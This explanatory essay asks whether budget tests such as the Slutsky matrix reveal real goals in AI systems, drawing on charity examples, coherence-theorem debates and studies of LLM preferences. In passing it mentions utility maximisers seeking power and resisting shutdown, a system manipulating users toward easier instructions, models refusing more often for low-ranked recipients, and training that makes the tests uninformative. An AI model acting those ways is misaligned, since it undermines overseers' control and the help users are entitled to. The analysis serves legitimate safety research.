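Suppose an AI system divides a charity's money among malaria nets, school meals and wells, and always spends 40, 30 and 30 per cent of the budget on them. With 100 dollars and every price at 1 dollar a unit, it buys (40, 30, 30), and its Slutsky matrix is:

| | Price of nets | Price of meals | Price of wells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nets | −24 | 12 | 12 |
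| Meals | 12 | −21 | 9 |
| Wells | 12 | 9 | −21 |

The system passes both conditions exactly, at any prices and budget. If a_i is the share spent on good i, each off-diagonal entry is

S_ij = a_i a_j w/(p_i p_j)

which stays the same when i and j change places. Negative semi-definiteness holds because v'Sv equals −w times the variance of the proportional price changes v_i/p_i, weighted by the shares, and a variance is never negative. This is Cobb–Douglas demand, and it maximises u = x_1^0.4 · x_2^0.3 · x_3^0.3.

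Passing both tests shows that a utility function describes an AI system's choices, but not that the function, or any goal corresponding to it, causes them. One line of code could pass by multiplying the budget by a fixed share for each good and dividing by the good's price to get the quantity to buy. The program never compares two bundles, and its spending would stay the same if the goods were relabelled.

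### Description and cause

An experimenter can look for a goal by changing something that matters to it while leaving prices and the budget alone. Suppose another donor has already paid for 30 wells in the same villages. A system that maximises u over everything the villages end up with would now buy 52 nets, 39 meals and only 9 wells. The one-line program would still buy 30 wells. Before the donation the two had identical Slutsky matrices. (A system that still buys 30 wells could have a different goal, such as making a contribution of its own, so a change in the purchases is more informative than no change.)

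Researchers can also look for utilities in a model's internal activity. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* describes fitting a utility function to a model's choices among 10,000 tasks, then training a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts those utilities from the internal activity. A successful probe might only be detecting the type of task, such as maths problems, if the model often chooses that type. The proposed check is to change the context so that the model's choices change. The probe's predictions should change with them if it detects how the model evaluates a task, rather than only what kind of task it is.

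For someone who only wants to predict purchases, the cause doesn't matter as long as conditions resemble those of the test. In the charity example, two of the three shares are enough to predict every order at any prices and budget, since they determine the third. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, criticise utility theory at length but agree that utility functions are useful in practice because they are compact. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, rely on this kind of description. They ask a model for its probabilities and decisions, then find the costs that would best explain the decisions. But once the other donor pays for the wells, the same formula still predicts the program's order and no longer predicts the goal-directed system's.

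Another objection is that a utility function can describe any behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that even an agent that does nothing maximises some utility function, such as one that scores exactly what it did as 1 and everything else as 0. This objection is weaker against a budget test, because the experimenter decides beforehand that utility may depend only on the quantities bought and can't be flat. An agent that does nothing fails the test because it leaves its budget unspent.

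### What the utility function leaves out

u and its logarithm rank bundles the same way, so they lead to the same purchases and the same Slutsky matrix above, but they can disagree about gambles. Suppose prices stay at 1 dollar and the charity lets the system choose between a certain budget of 100 dollars and a coin toss that gives 40 or 180. At fixed prices u is proportional to the budget, so a system that maximises the average of u takes the toss, which gives 110 dollars on average. A system that maximises the average of ln u takes the 100 dollars, because it values the toss at √(40 × 180), or about 85 dollars.

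A third system with the same matrix might judge every gamble by its worst outcome, and no expected utility function fits that rule. By a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, an agent's preferences fit an expected utility function exactly when they satisfy four axioms:

1. Completeness: for any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
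3. Independence: mixing two gambles with the same chance of a third leaves their ranking unchanged.
4. Continuity: a small enough change in probabilities does not reverse a strict preference.

The third system violates independence because it ranks two gambles as equally bad once a small chance of disaster is added to both, even if it preferred one before. Budget questions about guaranteed quantities cannot reveal this. Even when the goods are payouts from risky assets, as in the tests on GPT-3.5, passing shows only that some utility function over the payouts fits the choices. That function need not be an average of utility over the possible outcomes.

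### Answers and actions

A model may also pass because it recognises a textbook exercise. *STEER-ME* (Raman, Lundy and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of microeconomics questions, some of which require a model to derive demand from a utility function and a budget. Of the 27 models tested, o1-preview was the most accurate on the 13 topics it was given. Other leading models handled the basic properties of demand but struggled to find the cheapest way to reach a given level of utility. About half of GPT-4o's wrong answers to such questions gave the best bundle for a fixed budget instead. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones should find such problems easy.

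A model that knows textbook economics can make up a utility function, solve for the best bundle each time and answer with perfect consistency, even if it has no tendency to spend real money that way. Whether it treats a question as an exercise may depend on the wording. On some questions about economic welfare, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was 66 percentage points higher when the setting was consumer goods than when it was technology. Raman and colleagues think familiar goods such as apples and mugs help models recognise an economics problem. A budget question about coffee and sandwiches may therefore measure textbook knowledge more than a question about computing does.

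Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, tested whether five models act on the preferences they state. The models first chose between the two recipients in each of a series of pairs, drawn from 72 possible donation recipients. In separate queries, the researchers asked them to advise a user on dividing $100,000 among 36 of these recipients. The advice followed the stated preferences closely, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.91. All five models also refused more often to advise on recipients they had ranked low.

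The preferences had much less effect on the quality of the models' work. When models were told that a correct answer to a reading question would earn money for a recipient, two were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, one was less accurate, and two showed no clear relationship. For the model with the strongest relationship, the difference was under one percentage point. Slama and colleagues found no effect on longer tasks with tools, though they ran too few trials to detect a small one. They also kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, so a model that reasons for longer might behave differently.

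Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found a similar gap in seven models. Utility functions fitted to the models' choices between outcomes correctly predicted 94 per cent of choices held back for testing, but did not predict how well the models wrote. Zhou and Ackerman asked for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won a competition. Judges preferred the entry written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could write better, since entries written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8 per cent of their comparisons. Consequences could also affect quality, because entries that would fund something plainly harmful won only 40.5 per cent of the time against entries with no stated consequence.

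Preferences fitted to a model's answers can also mispredict its choices in games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* uses such preferences to predict models' choices in the last round of a game, when there are no later rounds to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the model's own payoff.

The 100,000-dollar question is the most like a budget question of all these tests, so there is some reason to expect consistency in budget answers to carry over to advice about money. However, the question involved no price changes. To predict what an agent will do with a real account, an experimenter should vary the prices within that task and calculate the Slutsky matrix from the agent's purchases.

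### Must a capable system have a utility function?

Some writers on AI safety expect advanced systems to have utility functions, whatever the results of tests on current models. They argue that an agent whose choices fit no expected utility function is liable to pursue a dominated strategy, one that is worse than another available strategy in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. They say advanced agents will not waste resources this way, so their choices will fit an expected utility function. Stephen Omohundro made a version of this argument in 2007, and Eliezer Yudkowsky later supported it by citing a large family of "coherence theorems".

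Elliott Thornley (2023), writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems*, replies that no theorem establishes the first step. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects expected utility with the four axioms but doesn't concern dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments constrain an agent's degrees of belief but not its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes completeness and transitivity.

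The remaining arguments are money-pump arguments, in which a series of trades leaves an agent worse off. They rest on assumptions that an agent may not satisfy. Thornley concentrates on completeness, which rules out preferential gaps. Someone has a preferential gap if they have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and still have none when the egg comes with an extra dollar. If they were indifferent, the extra dollar would settle the choice.

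An agent with this gap might swap the egg and the dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar. It can avoid this by never choosing an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down. Thornley argues that this policy never forces the agent to act against its preferences, provided its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades on offer.

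The dispute is about whether an option that is no longer available should still affect a choice. Johan Gustafsson, who has published money-pump arguments for all four axioms, assumes that it should not. Under Thornley's policy it does, because the agent with the album refuses the egg because of the dollar it gave up. Thornley adds that the argument about AI depends on what advanced systems will actually do, and that they have an obvious reason to adopt a policy that protects them.

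Commenters on Thornley's post objected that theorems about coherent agents plainly do exist, and that few of the writers he quotes had made such a strong claim. One found completeness a reasonable assumption and asked for a realistic example of a powerful, economically useful system without it. Thornley answered that what the theorems are called matters little, since the premise about dominated strategies is false on any definition.

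Wentworth and Lorell's pizza contract is a more substantial reply. It is meant to show that a system can gain by committing in advance to more complete preferences. The argument requires what they call strong incompleteness, where the system prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either A or B. They argue that without this pattern, a utility function already fits. They describe the argument as a sketch and point out weaknesses in it. The system's subagents ignore future trades when deciding on an offer but plan for them when signing the contract. Subagents that expect different offers may also find no terms that suit both. The argument gives a reason to expect some systems to complete their preferences, but it does not prove that all of them must.

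In consumer theory, any smooth demand function with an asymmetric Slutsky matrix has a Ville cycle. This is roughly the kind of theorem Thornley finds missing, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because it concerns rankings of bundles received with certainty, not gambles. It also assumes a demand function, which an agent with incomplete preferences may not have.

### Incomplete preferences in a budget test

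Suppose a system judges bundles of nets, meals and wells by two standards. The best budget shares are 50, 30 and 20 per cent by the first standard, and 30, 30 and 40 per cent by the second. The system prefers one bundle to another only if it is better by both standards. With 100 dollars and every price at 1 dollar, no affordable bundle is better by both standards than (50, 30, 20), (30, 30, 40) or any bundle on the line between them. All of these bundles are therefore acceptable to the system, and something other than its preferences has to determine which one it buys.

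If the system always picks the midpoint, it spends 40, 30 and 30 per cent and passes the Slutsky test exactly, as the one-line program does. If its choice within the range shifts with prices, symmetry can fail, as it does for a household whose members' bargaining power shifts. If the choice depends on what the system already holds, there is no demand function to test.

Offering swaps can reveal the gap. If the system holds (50, 30, 20) and is offered (31, 31, 41), it refuses because its original bundle is better by the first standard. If it holds (30, 30, 40) and is offered (51, 31, 21), it refuses because its original bundle is better by the second. No utility function that increases with every good fits both refusals. The first refusal would put (50, 30, 20) above (30, 30, 40), because (31, 31, 41) has more of every good than (30, 30, 40), and the second would imply the reverse. A general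 reluctance to trade would produce the same refusals, so the extra units need to be valuable enough to outweigh any plausible reluctance.

### What follows for safety

Passing the tests on choices among charitable goods such as nets, meals and wells reveals little about whether a system would resist being shut down. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite results showing that maximisers of a wide range of utility functions tend to seek power and avoid shutdown, but those results concern utility functions that cover the system's own future, which a function over three charitable goods does not. Resistance to shutdown also depends on what the utility function values. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that an agent that cares about human preferences would learn something from an order to shut down, and is unlikely to be indifferent between obeying it and evading it.

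Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest building systems that behave like tools, with complete preferences within each context but none between contexts. Such a system could pass a Slutsky test in every context. A system that adds up its rewards across contexts could too, so testing one context at a time can't distinguish the two. But the second system would have a reason to manipulate its users into giving instructions that are easier to satisfy.

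An experimenter could include shutdown in the test by adding hours of continued operation to the price list. If the system regularly gave up nets and wells for more running time, that would be a warning sign, though the system might only be playing a role. Buying none would be weaker evidence the other way, because the test covers a limited range of prices. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes giving shutdown instructions absolute priority, so that no benefit from other tasks could outweigh one. A buyer that gives good 1 absolute priority over good 2 spends everything on good 1, and its Slutsky matrix contains only zeros. But a buyer with the utility function 1,000x_1 + x_2 makes the same purchases as long as good 1 costs less than 1,000 times as much as good 2. The test therefore can't distinguish an absolute priority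 from a strong preference that would change the buyer's choices only at prices outside the tested range.

A system that fails the test can still have harmful aims or resist shutdown in some contexts. Failure also means that predictions from a fitted utility function will sometimes be wrong, which is a good reason to limit how much the system can spend without approval.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and reject rational choice theory as the standard for AI systems. In their view, rationality does not require completeness, and the theory gives no way to judge whether a system's preferences are acceptable. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) takes up their criticism and argues against using idealised rational agents in place of a deep understanding of human values.

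For many utility functions, finding the best option is computationally intractable, so an agent may be able to choose consistently enough to pass budget tests only by serving its original aims less well. For example, a charity system's aims might depend on complicated interactions between meals and wells. If it spent a fixed share of its budget on each to save computation, it would pass the tests, but it might buy worse bundles than an inconsistent system that tried to work out the interactions.

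This is an argument against aiming for consistency in everything a system does. It is a weaker objection to a Slutsky test in one domain. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people usually weigh their values against each other within a single context, and that a local utility function can then represent the result.

### Training a system to pass

A pass is weaker evidence of a goal if developers have trained the system to pass. Suppose, for illustration, that without such training, 90 per cent of systems with a stable goal for the goods would pass, as would 10 per cent of systems with no such goal. A pass then multiplies the odds that a system has a stable goal by nine. If training on a penalty like the one Andrews proposes raises the pass rates to 99 and 95 per cent, a pass multiplies the odds by only 1.04. A pass still shows that the purchases are consistent, which may be all the owner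 of a purchasing agent needs.

Aguiar and Kashaev worry that the penalty could interfere with training in unexpected ways, and they note that someone has to choose how much weight to give it. The artificial purchase histories they made for their own forecasting model show that choices can be consistent without serving a goal. For each set of prices, a computer splits an artificial buyer's budget at random. It keeps the split if the buyer's choices so far still satisfy GARP, and otherwise draws another. By Afriat's theorem, each consistent history produced this way fits some utility function, although the computer didn't use one to make the choices.

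After either kind of training, evidence about a system's goals has to come from questions the training did not cover. Candidates include the donated wells, the swaps with a few extra units, the choice between a certain budget and a coin toss, and purchases the system makes in real work. These would also lose their value as evidence if developers trained on them.
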